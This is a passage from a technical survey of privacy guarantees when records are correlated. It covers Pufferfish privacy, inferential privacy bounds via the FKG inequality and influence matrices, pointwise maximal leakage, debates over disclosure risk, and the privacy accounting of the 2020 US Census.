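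If all the weight is on one D′, the inequality is the familiar bound on the odds ratio of two databases. Bai and colleagues also prove that if a minimal set of these inequalities includes one that spreads its weight over several databases, the set can fail after *post-processing* (any further computation on the published output). A collection of Pufferfish mechanisms whose guarantees add up and survive post-processing must therefore satisfy the same kind of bounds as differential privacy on particular pairs of databases.

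Their way round the problem follows from this. The owner uses ordinary differentially private mechanisms and calculates what they guarantee for the listed secrets and priors. For each secret, the owner sets aside the b entries of the database that are most closely tied to it. Let a(b) be the largest logarithm of the factor by which the probability of all the other entries can differ between the two secrets. A mechanism whose output probabilities change by at most e^ε when one entry changes then satisfies Pufferfish privacy at

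b · ε + a(b).

The b entries can change the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^(bε), and the weights on the remaining entries differ by a factor of at most e^(a(b)). The owner can choose the b that minimizes bε + a(b).

For example, a fitness tracker records every minute whether its wearer is sitting or walking, and the secret is the activity in one particular minute. Suppose sitting and walking are equally common, and the wearer continues the previous minute's activity with probability 3/4. The tracker publishes the number of minutes spent walking, with noise at ε = 0.1 per entry. Bai and colleagues' formula for such chains gives a(1) = 2.20 and a(7) = 0.25. The best choice is b = 7, the minute itself and three on either side, which gives 7 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.95.

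The penalty a(b) comes from the data, not the mechanism, so the combined bound for several releases includes it only once. Ten such releases together satisfy a bound of 10 × 0.1 + 2.20 = 3.2 with b = 1, whereas adding ten separate bounds of 0.95 would give 9.5.

The method needs an upper limit on a(b), and finding a tight one can require searching through many ways of splitting the database. If the owner's probabilities for the remaining entries may be wrong by up to 20 per cent in either direction, a(b) rises by at most ln(1.2/0.8), about 0.41. Strong correlations still weaken the guarantee substantially. With identical twins, a(b) is infinite until the b entries include both twins' records, so the guarantee for each is again 2ε.

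### Joint observations under metric privacy

The same doubling appears in metric privacy when one person sends several related reports. Andrés and colleagues had already noted that n separately perturbed locations satisfy only nε, because the locations may be correlated. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)*, measure this effect by dividing the logarithm of an odds ratio by the distance between the two values. For a single report, or for reports about independent values, limiting this measure to ε is equivalent to metric privacy at ε.

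In their example, each of two records holds one of two secret values at distance 1, and the records differ 98 per cent of the time. A mechanism reports each record correctly with probability 0.72. One report changes the odds on its record by a factor of 0.72/0.28, about 2.6, so the leakage is ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.944, within a budget of 1. If the two reports differ, as the observer expects, each adds to the evidence from the other, and the odds on the first record change by a factor of 6.3. The leakage is then 1.846, just under the 2 × 0.944 = 1.888 that would be possible if the records always differed.

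Such a figure can't be calculated for real text, whose prior is unknown, so Chen and colleagues trained neural networks to guess personal details in text from perturbed *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. A transformer network reached a leakage of about 0.33 against a mechanism that satisfied metric privacy for each record. They then used the trained attacker to adjust the noise, which cut the leakage to about 0.12 at a similar level of usefulness.

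These figures are less exact than the 1.846 because Chen and colleagues turn each network's guess into probabilities using a formula with adjustable sharpness, and the measured leakage depends on that setting. Noise tuned against one trained attacker is also not guaranteed to protect against a better one.

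## How far differential privacy limits inference under correlation, 2016

The methods of the previous section start from a list of secrets and priors and look for a mechanism that protects them. A regulator usually has less control. It can require every hospital to satisfy differential privacy at some ε, but the hospitals choose which statistics to publish and how to add the noise. To analyse this situation, Ghosh and Kleinberg fix ε and a prior over databases, then consider the largest factor by which an output of any ε-differentially private mechanism could change the odds between two values of one person's record. The logarithm of that factor is ν, the parameter of per-person inferential privacy.

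For n people, ν always lies between ε and nε. As earlier sections showed, ν = ε if the records are independent, and ν = 2ε if Athena has an identical twin in the database. If all n people are clones of Athena, the only possible databases are n zeros and n ones, which are n steps apart, so ν = nε. No prior gives a larger ν, since no two databases are more than n steps apart. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets* proves a similar result for pointwise maximal leakage, which the next section explains. For any ε, there are correlated databases for which some ε-differentially private mechanism leaks almost as much about an entry as publishing the entry would.

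Most real data fall between these extremes, where ν is hard to compute. Even if each record is a single bit, finding the worst mechanism means solving an optimisation problem with one unknown for each possible database (the probability of the output on that database) and constraints for each neighbouring pair. With thirty people, there are more than a billion unknowns.

### Bits that tend to agree

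Ghosh and Kleinberg found a formula for one important case, in which the bits are *positively affiliated*. For two databases x and y, let x ∨ y be the database that has a 1 wherever either of them does, and x ∧ y the one that has a 1 only where both do. A prior μ is positively affiliated if, for every x and y,

μ(x ∨ y) · μ(x ∧ y) ≥ μ(x) · μ(y).

For two people, this means μ(11) · μ(00) is at least μ(10) · μ(01), so the bits agree at least as often as they would if they were independent. For more people, it means any two bits are positively correlated or independent, even after the observer learns all the others. Economists apply the same condition to bidders' valuations in auctions.

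Write q for e^−ε and N for the number of other people whose bit is 1. The largest factor by which any output can raise the odds that Athena's bit is 0 is then

e^ε · E[q^N | Athena = 0] / E[q^N | Athena = 1],

where E stands for the average under the observer's prior. The e^ε comes from Athena's own record and the rest from everyone else's. For outputs that point towards 1, N counts the zeros instead and the two averages change places. The larger of the two factors is e^ν.

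At small ε, q^N is close to 1 − εN, and the formula for either direction reduces to

ν ≈ ε · (1 + E[N | Athena = 1] − E[N | Athena = 0]).

ν is approximately ε times the number of extra 1s the observer expects in the whole database if Athena's bit is 1 rather than 0. That number is 1 for independent records, 2 for twins and n for clones.

An output attains the worst case if its probability falls by the full factor q for every extra 1 in the database, so that it is proportional to q^|x|, where |x| is the number of ones. The proof compares an arbitrary output with this extreme one:

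1. Let p(x) be the probability of the arbitrary output in database x, and let f(x) = p(x)/q^|x|. Changing a 0 to a 1 lowers p by at most a factor of q, by differential privacy, and lowers q^|x| by exactly that factor. So f never falls when a 0 becomes a 1.
2. Let μ* be the observer's posterior after the extreme output, which is proportional to μ(x) · q^|x|. It is still positively affiliated, because x ∨ y and x ∧ y together contain as many ones as x and y do, so the powers of q cancel.
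3. Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre proved in 1971 that under such a distribution, two quantities that never fall when a 0 becomes a 1 cannot be negatively correlated. This is the *FKG inequality*. Both f and Athena's bit are quantities of this kind, so under μ* the average of f is at least as high when her bit is 1 as when it is 0.
4. Since p(x) = q^|x| · f(x), the odds of 0 against 1 after the arbitrary output equal the odds under μ* times the average of f given 0, divided by the average of f given 1. That last quotient is at most 1, so the extreme output raises the odds at least as much. ∎

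Standard mechanisms can attain the worst case. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of ones with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. The published figure is 0 or less if the noise is −|x| or lower, which has probability ½ · e^(−ε|x|). This is proportional to q^|x|, so a figure of 0 or less attains the worst case for evidence that Athena's bit is 0, and a figure of n or more attains it for evidence that the bit is 1. Ruth and Omar's coin flips attain it too, because "0, 0" has probability 9/16, 3/16 or 1/16 when the database contains zero, one or two ones.

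### Two people whose bits match with probability r

Let Ruth's and Omar's bits each be 0 or 1 with probability ½, and let them match with probability r. If r is at least ½, the prior is positively affiliated, and the formula gives an odds ratio of

(r + (1 − r)q) / ((1 − r)q + rq²).

At e^ε = 3, q is 1/3.

| Probability that the bits match | Worst odds ratio for Ruth | Her highest posterior, from a prior of ½ |
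|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 1 (twins) | 9 | 0.9 |

At r = 0.9, Ruth's own record contributes a factor of 3 and Omar's contributes 7/3. If the hospital deleted her record before computing anything, a release could still change her odds by a factor of 7/3. With Laplace noise on the count, the published figure is at most 0 or at least 2 about 53 per cent of the time, and any such figure changes her odds by the full factor of 7.

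The same table covers bits that tend to differ. If they match with probability 0.1, swapping the labels 0 and 1 for Omar's bit gives r = 0.9 and leaves the set of differentially private mechanisms unchanged. The worst mechanism then counts Ruth's ones and Omar's zeros.

### Why correlation between pairs is not enough

Ghosh and Kleinberg show that the noisy count need not be the worst mechanism, even when every two people's bits are positively correlated. In their counterexample, 50 people besides Athena are in ten groups of five. The bits are random, except that every group has an even number of ones if Athena's bit is 0 and an odd number if it is 1. Any two bits in the database are independent, and even the bits of four members of a group reveal nothing about Athena's.

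A mechanism counts how many of the ten groups have an odd number of ones, adds 1 if Athena's bit is 1, and publishes the total with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Changing anyone's bit moves the total by 1, so the mechanism is ε-differentially private. But every group has an odd number of ones exactly when Athena's bit is 1, so the true total is 0 if her bit is 0 and 11 if it is 1, and the inferential privacy parameter ν is 11ε. At ε = 0.1, the output can change the odds that her bit is 1 by a factor of 3.0. A noisy count of all the ones would change them by a factor of barely more than 1.105.

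Adding a small chance that all 51 people have the same bit makes every pair positively correlated and hardly changes these figures. The proof above fails here because Athena's bit depends on whether a number is odd, and that can alternate as more bits become 1. The strength of the correlation between each person's record and Athena's therefore does not determine how much a release can reveal about her.

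### A bound for weak correlations

The second theorem makes no assumption about the direction of the correlations and allows records with any finite number of values. It uses a measure of how much one person's record affects a prediction of another's. Suppose the observer predicts Athena's record from everyone else's. If changing only Omar's record can change the probability of any statement about Athena's record by a factor of at most e^(2γ), then γ is the *multiplicative influence* of Omar on Athena. The influences of all pairs form the *influence matrix* Γ, in which each row lists the influences on one person.

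If the sum of every row is at most 1 − δ, for some δ > 0, then

ν ≤ 2ε/δ.

The bound on ν does not depend on the number of people. Suppose each of a thousand people has four friends, and changing one friend's record alters any prediction by a factor of at most e^0.25, about 1.28. Each friend's influence is then at most 0.125, and each row of the influence matrix sums to at most 0.5. At ε = 0.1, ν is therefore at most 0.4, so no output changes anyone's odds by more than a factor of 1.5. The general bound, nε, would be 100. A regulator who wants ν to be at most 0.1 in this population can require ε = 0.025.

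The 1/δ comes from adding up chains of influence. A signal about Omar affects beliefs about Athena both directly and through one or more other people. The matrix Γ describes the direct effects, Γ² those through one intermediary, and Γ³ those through two. If every row of Γ sums to at most 1 − δ, every row of Γᵏ sums to at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, and the series 1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … adds up to 1/δ.

Ghosh and Kleinberg adapted this argument from statistical physics. Around 1970 Roland Dobrushin studied systems in which each atom's state depends on its neighbours'. He showed that if the total influence on every atom is below 1, only one distribution for the whole system fits the local rules, and correlations die out quickly with distance. Dobrushin measured influence by differences between probabilities, but privacy requires a ratio, as in the definition of differential privacy.

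The bound is loose even in simple cases. When records are independent, every influence is zero and δ = 1, so the bound is 2ε, while the true value is ε. The extra factor of 2 arises because the proof bounds the posterior probabilities of the two values separately, allowing each to move by up to ε. With independent records, they cannot both move that far in opposite directions.

For Ruth and Omar at r = 0.75, changing Omar's bit can raise the probability that Ruth's is 1 from 0.25 to 0.75, a factor of 3. The influence is ½ · ln 3 = 0.55, and δ is 0.45. At e^ε = 3 the theorem gives ν ≤ 4.9, while the exact value is ln 5 = 1.61 and the ceiling for two people is 2ε = 2.20. For two people, the theorem's bound is never tighter than this ceiling, and the theorem stops applying when r exceeds 0.88, where the influence reaches 1.

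It also does not apply to an observer who is unsure about the population. The insurer in the smoking study thought it equally likely that 2 or 20 per cent of smokers get lung disease. Given suitable records for the other smokers, changing one person's record can shift the insurer's view of which rate is right, and so every prediction. Each smoker's influence on each other smoker is then roughly a half, and with 10,000 smokers the rows sum to thousands. The formula for affiliated bits does apply here, and at ε = 0.1 it gives a largest odds ratio of about 6.7, most of which comes from learning that the rate is 2 per cent.

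### A family tree

Ghosh and Kleinberg use the Greek god Zeus and his descendants to show how correlations with many people can accumulate. Zeus's bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each child's bit matches its parent's with probability p. They ask whether a few close relatives reveal more about Zeus's bit than a "dragnet" of distant ones.

The probability that a descendant k generations below Zeus has a 1 is higher by (2p − 1)^k if Zeus has a 1 than if he has a 0. If everyone has d children, there are d^k such descendants, so for small ε generation k adds (d(2p − 1))^k · ε to ν. When d(2p − 1) is below 1, each generation adds less than the one before, and the total stays below ε/(1 − d(2p − 1)) however large the family is. When it is above 1, each generation adds more than the one before. If everyone has two children, d(2p − 1) equals 1 at p = 0.75.

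At larger ε the generations no longer simply add up, but the worst odds ratio follows from a short recursion. Let R_k be the ratio for somebody with k generations of descendants. Then R_0 = e^ε, and

R_{k+1} = e^ε · [(pR_k + 1 − p) / (p + (1 − p)R_k)]^d.

The bracket is the evidence that one child's branch of the family provides about the parent, weakened because the child may not match. The d branches multiply, and the parent's own record adds the factor e^ε. For two children each and ε = 0.1, this gives:

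| Generations of descendants | People | Worst odds ratio for Zeus, p = 0.7 | Worst odds ratio for Zeus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 63 | 1.44 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 1.56 | 7.05 |
| Unlimited | | 1.60 | 8.89 |

These worst outputs almost never occur in a large family. At p = 0.8, a noisy count of 0 or less has a probability of about 3 per cent with five generations, but only about 10^−37 with ten. The parameter ν does not depend on these probabilities, and neither does ε in strict differential privacy.

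### Sharp transitions

The jump at p = 0.75 also occurs in magnets. In the *Ising model*, a standard model of magnetism, each atom points up or down and tends to agree with its neighbours. Ghosh and Kleinberg show that affiliated bits behave exactly like these atoms. The observer's prior corresponds to the distribution of the atoms' directions, and an extreme output to an external magnetic field of strength ε/2. The average direction of one atom in that field then determines Athena's ν.

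If its atoms interact strongly enough, a magnet stays magnetised as the external field shrinks towards zero. Similarly, for Zeus with p = 0.8 and two children each, the worst odds ratio in very large families approaches 6.85 rather than 1 as ε shrinks towards zero. So for every positive ε, there is a family large enough that some output changes his odds by a factor of more than 6.85. A regulator who knows the family's size n can still protect him by choosing a small enough ε, because ν is at most nε, but no single positive ε works for families of every size.

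Under some priors, ν also rises sharply when ε crosses a threshold. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that for any ε₀ < ε₁, there is a prior for which ν is close to ε₀ when ε = ε₀ but arbitrarily large when ε = ε₁. They mention a case in which raising ε from 0.19 to 0.2 raises ν from 0.2 to 20.

A family tree can produce those figures. Suppose Zeus has thirteen generations of descendants, with two children per parent, making 16,383 people in all, and p = 0.993. To make ones rarer, the prior probability of each database is multiplied by e^−0.195 for every 1 it contains, then rescaled. The observer then gives Zeus about a 1 in 24,000 chance of having a 1. An extreme output favours 1 over 0 by a factor of e^ε for each person. At ε = 0.19 this is too small to offset the factor of e^−0.195, so the observer still expects almost everyone to have a 0, and Zeus's chance of having a 1 rises only to about 1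 in 20,000. At ε = 0.2 the output more than offsets it, leaving a net factor of e^0.005 per person in favour of 1. Over 16,383 people who nearly always agree, that is enough to convince the observer that almost everyone has a 1, and the odds that Zeus does become about 20,000 to 1 in favour.

The observer would give such an output a probability below 10^−1300, so although the example shows that ν can jump, it is weak evidence that a regulator should worry about the difference between 0.19 and 0.2.

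Ghosh and Kleinberg also use family trees to argue that the bound 2ε/δ is tight up to a constant factor. They take the influence between parent and child to be ½ · ln(p/(1 − p)), which is right only for a person with a single relative. In the tree where each person has two children and p = 0.7, this formula gives 0.42. But when two of a person's three close relatives have a 0, the person's chance of a 1 is 0.07 if the third also has a 0 and 0.30 if the third has a 1, so the influence is at least 0.71.

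With the corrected influences and many children per parent, the rows already sum to 1 when the correlation between parent and child is about 64 per cent of its value at the transition. At that correlation the bound 2ε/δ is infinite, but ν is only about 2.8ε at small ε, so the trees do not show that the bound is tight.

### What later work has taken up

Ghosh and Kleinberg closed by asking, among other open questions, how to design mechanisms for a given inferential guarantee instead of analysing mechanisms designed for differential privacy. Song and colleagues were working on this at the same time. Besides the Wasserstein mechanism, they proposed the *Markov quilt mechanism*, which uses noise to hide the entries near a secret and accounts separately for the weak influence of distant ones. The 2026 method of Bai and colleagues, with its bound bε + a(b), also treats near and distant entries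 separately.

Song and colleagues compared their quilt mechanism with noise based on the influence matrix. One data set recorded the activity of 92 people about every 12 seconds for a week, and another recorded one household's electricity use every minute for about two years. The quilt mechanism worked for both. The influence matrix worked for neither, because its *spectral norm*, a measure of its overall size, was too large. The norm must be below 1 for the theorem to apply. At ε = 1, the quilt mechanism estimated the share of readings at each of 51 levels of household power use with a total error of 0.019. Noise that treated all the readings as one record gave an error of 103, although the true shares add up to only 1. On simulated data with weaker correlations, where the influence matrix could also be used, the quilt mechanism was much more accurate in some cases and somewhat less accurate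 in others.

Chakrabarti, Gao and colleagues calculated the odds ratio almost exactly for a sequence of bits that are each randomised separately, in *Optimal Local Bayesian Differential Privacy over Markov Chains* (2022). Suppose a heart-rate monitor records each minute whether the rate is raised, each reading matches the previous one with probability 3/4, and the monitor flips each reading with probability 1/4, so that e^ε = 3. In a long sequence, the worst odds ratio for a reading in the middle is 13.9. The sequence is positively affiliated and an output of all zeros is extreme, so by the theorem for affiliated bits no other mechanism with e^ε = 3 can give a larger ratio. To lower the ratio to 3, the monitor would have to flip 41 per cent of readings.

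Chakrabarti and colleagues also prove that the worst case is an observer who knows none of the readings. Someone who already knows the neighbouring minutes has less left to learn from the noisy ones. Chakrabarti and colleagues then trained a neural network to infer heart rates from real recordings that did not follow the model exactly, and it did not exceed their bound. This supports the bound in practice but does not prove it for such data, since a better attacker might infer more.

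Their calculation also bears on another of the open questions, how a person's exposure depends on their position in a network. For the first or last reading in the sequence, the worst odds ratio is 6.5, because evidence comes from only one side. Ghosh and Kleinberg had suggested comparing the centre of a star-shaped network with its tips, and their own formula settles this for small ε. If ten people each match a central person with probability 0.7, ν is about 5ε for the centre and 2.8ε for each of the others.

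Deleting data without adding noise can also meet an inferential guarantee. Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026), in *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, consider a sequence of bits in which one person has asked for the first bit to be erased, but the later bits still carry information about it. The data owner decides separately for each later bit whether to release it exactly or blank it out, and wants to release as many as possible while limiting the odds ratio for the erased bit.

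If each bit matches the one before with probability 3/4 and both values are equally common, seeing only the next bit changes the odds on the erased one by a factor of 3. Seeing only the second, third or fourth bit after it would change them by a factor of 1.67, 1.29 or 1.13. To keep the factor below 1.2, the owner must also blank out the next three bits, but can release everything from the fourth onwards because later bits add nothing once the fourth is known.

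If one value is much rarer than the other, the owner can do better. Massny and colleagues prove that, near the erased bit, the best rule always blanks out one value and blanks out the other only some of the time. Releasing more of one bit limits how much of the next the owner can release, so they choose the probabilities for the whole sequence together.

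## Posterior-to-prior ratios as a measure of disclosure, 2018–2026

Every guarantee so far limits the odds between two states, or between two values of one record. Another line of work measures how much likelier a signal makes a single value. When Ruth and Omar both reported 1, the state 11 became 6.25 times as likely.

*Pointwise maximal leakage* is the natural logarithm of the largest such factor over all states. For a secret x with prior P(x) and an output y,

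ℓ(y) = ln max_x [P(x | y) / P(x)] = ln max_x [P(y | x) / P(y)],

where the two forms agree by Bayes' rule. The output "1, 1" has a leakage of ln 6.25, about 1.83, because the other three states have smaller factors.

### What an observer gains by guessing

In 2018 Ibrahim Issa, Aaron Wagner and Sudeep Kamath proposed measuring a leak by how much it helps someone guess, averaged over the possible outputs. Sara Saeidian and three colleagues later dropped the averaging and gave each output its own figure, which is why the measure is called "pointwise".

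One version of their definition uses a *gain function*, a non-negative reward g(x, w) for making the guess w when the secret is x. The leakage compares the best expected reward after the output with the best expected reward before it, and takes the largest quotient over all gain functions. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* recalls the theorem that this quotient equals the largest posterior-to-prior ratio. Write L for that ratio. For any guess w, the expected reward after the output is

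Σ_x P(x | y) · g(x, w) ≤ L · Σ_x P(x) · g(x, w),

so no gain function gives a quotient above L. To reach L, let the observer bet on the state at fair odds, so that a unit staked on x pays 1/P(x) if x is right. Before the signal, every bet returns one unit on average. After "1, 1", a bet on the state 11 pays 100 with probability 0.0625 and returns 6.25 on average.

The maximum over gain functions matters because a single guessing task can make a revealing signal look harmless. Suppose an observer wants to guess Ruth and Omar's complete state. Before the signal, the best guess is 00, which is right with probability 0.81. After the signal "1, 1", the best guess is still 00, but the probability that it is right falls to 0.5625.

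### Leakage against the pairwise conditions

Under the all-pairs condition no state's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^ε, so the leakage of every output is at most ε. The same cap holds for *mutual information*, the average of ln(P(x | y) / P(x)) over the states and outputs that actually occur. No term in that average exceeds the leakage of its output, so mutual information is at most ε nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

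Under the neighbouring-pairs condition, two databases of n people can be n steps apart, so the path argument gives nε instead of ε for both quantities. The table shows the largest leakage each condition allows.

| Condition at ε | About Ruth's record | About the whole database |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | ε | ε |
| Neighbouring pairs, independent records | ε | nε |
| Neighbouring pairs, any prior | nε | nε |

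Suppose a thousand people have independent, uniform random bits, and each person reports theirs by randomized response with e^ε = 3. Each report carries 0.131 nats about its bit, so the thousand reports carry 131 nats about the database, well below the cap of 1,099. A signal that satisfies the all-pairs bound at the same ε carries at most 1.1 nats about all thousand people.

Conversely, a limit on leakage does not imply the pairwise bound at the same ε. No posterior exceeds 1, so no output can leak more than ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the rarest state. Publishing the result of a fair coin toss therefore leaks only ln 2, about 0.69, yet it breaks the pairwise bound at every finite ε because it turns even odds into certainty. A leakage limit of ln 2 thus places no restriction on what a signal reveals about the coin. A limit of 0.5 does restrict the signal, but it lets the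 observer reach a probability of 0.82, or odds of 4.7 to 1, whereas the pairwise condition at ε = 0.5 allows odds of at most 1.65 to 1.

Leakage also does not measure how far probabilities fall. If a hundred suspects are equally likely and a signal rules one out, the probability of each of the others rises by a factor of 100/99. The leakage is only about 0.01, but the odds of the cleared suspect against any other fall to zero.

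Both gaps close if the cap on leakage has to hold for each record under every independent prior, because that requirement is equivalent to the neighbouring-pairs condition. Extremely lopsided priors do the work in that equivalence, and an agency that can rule them out may add less noise. Zhao, Saeidian and Oechtering (2026), in *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries*, keep the records independent but assume that every value of a record has a prior probability of at least α. For a count of people with some condition, published with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, their bound reduces to

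ℓ ≤ −ln(α + (1 − α) · e^−ε),

which is below ε whenever α is positive. Suppose an agency wants no one's probability to grow by more than a factor of 2.5.

| Least probability of either value (α) | Largest ε that meets the target | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | no limit | 0 |

In the last row the ceiling on leakage is ln(1/0.4) = ln 2.5, so the agency could publish everybody's record and still meet its target. Zhao and colleagues note this ceiling. The reduction in noise is real when α is small, but anyone who sets a leakage target has to check the maximum possible leakage first.

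### A differentially private release that leaks almost everything

The ceiling also gives a way to say how bad a leak is, by comparing it with the leak from publishing the record itself. Saeidian, Tobias Oechtering and Mikael Skoglund prove in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* that for every ε > 0 and every δ > 0, however small, there are a database, an ε-differentially private mechanism and an output whose leakage about one person's record is within δ of that ceiling. (This δ has nothing to do with the additive constant in the looser version of differential privacy.)

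The proof uses a noisy count. Ruth works with ten colleagues, and their employer publishes the number of vaccinated people with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The observer's prior probability that Ruth is unvaccinated is 0.1. With probability η = 0.5, all ten colleagues have the same status as Ruth. Otherwise, each of the other 1,023 combinations of their statuses is equally likely.

Suppose the published count is 0 or less. With |x| vaccinated people this has probability ½ · q^|x|, where q = e^−1 ≈ 0.368. Summed over all patterns of ten bits, q^|x| comes to (1 + q)^10 ≈ 22.93. The probability of such an output is therefore

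- ½ · [0.5 + (0.5/1023) · (22.93 − 1)] = ½ · 0.5107 if Ruth is unvaccinated, and
- ½ · [0.5 · q^11 + (0.5/1023) · q · (22.93 − q^10)] = ½ · 0.0041 if she is vaccinated.

Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.1 · 0.5107 / (0.1 · 0.5107 + 0.9 · 0.0041) = 0.93 that she is unvaccinated. The leakage is therefore ln 9.3 = 2.23, and the maximum is ln 10 = 2.30. Simplifying the denominator, as in the published proof, gives a lower bound of 0.83 on the posterior. If the eleven records were independent, no output could raise the observer's posterior above 0.23.

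As the number of colleagues n grows, the patterns in which they differ from Ruth contribute less to the probability of a low count, roughly in proportion to ((1 + q)/2)^n, and the posterior tends to 1. With a smaller ε the posterior still tends to 1, but it takes more colleagues to get close. At ε = 0.1, a hundred colleagues are enough for a posterior of 0.94, whereas with independent records it could be at most 0.11.

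The correlations look strong, and Saeidian and her co-authors concede that readers may find them pathological. They reply that the theorem still holds if η shrinks as the database grows, as fast as 1/n or 1/n², because the other patterns fade exponentially. That is true, but a smaller η weakens the example by making the revealing output rarer. With η = 0.5, that output occurs about a quarter of the time if Ruth is unvaccinated. With a thousand colleagues and η = 1/n², its probability is about one in two million even if she is unvaccinated. Her colleagues' records are then nearly always a random pattern, and an observer learns little about her from the count. The theorem concerns the worst output, as ε does, but how much a realistic observer learns depends on how often that output occurs.

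### Absolute, relative and counterfactual risk

Deleting Ruth's record before counting would not have helped her much, because a published count of 0 or less from her ten colleagues alone would still have raised the observer's probability from 0.1 to 0.83. Whether the employer's release disclosed something about Ruth therefore depends on whether one compares the observer's belief after the release with the belief before it, or with the belief the observer would have reached had her record been deleted. Statistical agencies have publicly argued over which comparison to use.

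*Absolute disclosure risk* is the posterior probability itself. *Relative disclosure risk* is the posterior divided by the prior. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's posterior-to-posterior approach makes a counterfactual comparison between the posterior and the one the observer would have reached without the person's own record. The table compares four cases.

| Case | Prior | Posterior | Posterior without the person's record | Posterior ÷ prior |
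|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in the smoking study, ε = 0.1 | 11% | about 20% | about 20% | 1.8 |
| Ruth, to an observer who knows all other records, ε = 0.1 | 10% | at most 10.9% | 10% | 1.09 |
| Ruth and her ten colleagues, ε = 1, count of 0 or less | 10% | 93% | 83% | 9.3 |
| A man whose neighbour knows all other records and is nearly sure, ε = 0.1 | 95% | at most 95.5% | 95% | 1.005 |

An agency that refused any release with a posterior above 90 per cent would have to block some that tell an observer almost nothing, because the observer was already almost as sure beforehand. David McClure and Jerome Reiter made this objection in 2012, and Sørensen and colleagues follow them in arguing that a release adds negligible risk if it barely changes the probability. The posterior-to-prior ratio, however, can exaggerate disclosure when the prior is very small. It treats a rise from one in a million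 to one in ten thousand as a hundredfold disclosure, though nobody would act on either figure.

In 2023 Ron Jarmin of the US Census Bureau, Reiter and other colleagues judged the three approaches against a common list of criteria. None met all of them, but the counterfactual comparison met the most and absolute risk the fewest. A group led by the economist V. Joseph Hotz responded in the same journal in 2024 with an article on "the key role of absolute risk".

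Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) had already argued for the counterfactual comparison in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. Two of the eight authors, Kifer and Machanavajjhala, had begun the dispute over correlated records with their 2011 objection. In the 2022 paper they agree with McSherry that an unwanted inference is a breach only if the person's own record caused it. By this test, the employer's count did little to breach Ruth's privacy.

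They add another objection to comparing the posterior with the prior, that no choice of priors is safe against what observers may know in future. The familiar objections are that no bound holds for every prior and that scientific findings count as disclosures.

Pointwise maximal leakage partly answers the objection about scientific findings. Its prior is the distribution that generated the data, so the observer is assumed to know facts about the population already. Suppose an insurer knows that 20 per cent of smokers get lung disease. Given that rate, the smokers' outcomes are independent, and at ε = 0.1 no output leaks more than 0.08 about Alice. The insurer in the earlier example did not know whether the rate was 2 or 20 per cent, and for that insurer a count near 2,000 leaks 0.6. The measure therefore separates findings about smokers from facts about Alice only if the observer is assumed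 to know the findings in advance. Even when the observer knows the distribution, which includes Ruth's tie to her colleagues, the count still exposes her.

Kifer and colleagues also tighten the counterfactual bound. Kasiviswanathan and Smith replaced the person's record with a fixed default, which limits the ratio of the two posteriors to e^(2ε). Kifer and colleagues replace it with a random draw from what the observer would believe about the person after seeing everyone else's records. The output then has the same overall probability with the real record as with the replacement, so the denominators in Bayes' rule cancel, and the ratio lies between e^−ε and e^ε for every prior. In the example of the ten colleagues, this raises the posterior without Ruth's real record from 83 per cent to 92 per cent, while the posterior with her record is 93 per cent.

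### The 2020 US Census

Their paper was mainly meant to explain the protection of the 2020 US Census. The redistricting data that the Census Bureau published in August 2021 were the first census results with a formal privacy guarantee. Six of the paper's eight authors worked at the Bureau, though they wrote in their own names.

The Bureau added noise from a whole-number version of the normal distribution to millions of counts. Such noise satisfies ε-differential privacy for no finite ε, because its tails fall off so fast that an extreme output can be arbitrarily many times more likely under one database than under its neighbour. The Bureau instead used *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, which limits how often large ratios occur. Let L be the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under the true database than under a neighbouring one. ε-differential privacy keeps L at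 or below ε for every output. Zero-concentrated differential privacy with parameter ρ requires the average of e^(tL) to be at most e^(t(t+1)ρ) for every t > 0. Normal noise of variance σ² on a count that one person can change by 1 meets this requirement with ρ = 1/(2σ²), and L is then normally distributed with mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

The published data have ρ = 2.63. Against an attacker trying to tell two possible records of one person apart, this gives the same weak protection as adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.44 to a single yes-or-no answer coded as 0 or 1. An attacker who accepts a 5 per cent rate of false alarms detects the second record 74 per cent of the time. Kifer and colleagues checked this figure for the Bureau's whole-number noise by simulating a million outputs under each hypothesis.

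They point out that 2.63 is the total for a pair of records that differ in everything, including location, and that most privacy concerns involve records that differ in fewer ways. If the attacker knows Jessie's *block group*, a cluster of neighbouring blocks, and wants to know the block, only the block-level counts are relevant, since the totals for the block group, the county and the state do not depend on which block it is. The block-level counts used a ρ of only 0.11.

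| What the attacker wants to learn | ρ | Detection at 5% false alarms | Median factor in favour of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 2.63 | 74% | 14 |
| Race, and block within the census tract | 1.32 | 49% | 3.7 |
| Race | 0.95 | 40% | 2.6 |
| Block within the tract | 0.93 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Voting age, and block within the block group | 0.56 | 28% | 1.7 |
| Block within the block group | 0.11 | 12% | 1.1 |

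The first three columns are from Kifer and colleagues, and the last follows from the normal distribution of L. A block houses about 50 people on average. The last row means that the published data hardly help anyone tell whether Jessie lives in one block of her block group or another.

These figures apply only to attackers whose beliefs about the other records are the same whichever record Jessie has. Those beliefs can otherwise be anything, including that the other records depend on one another. The figures therefore don't cover an attacker who knows that people in Jessie's household tend to share her race.

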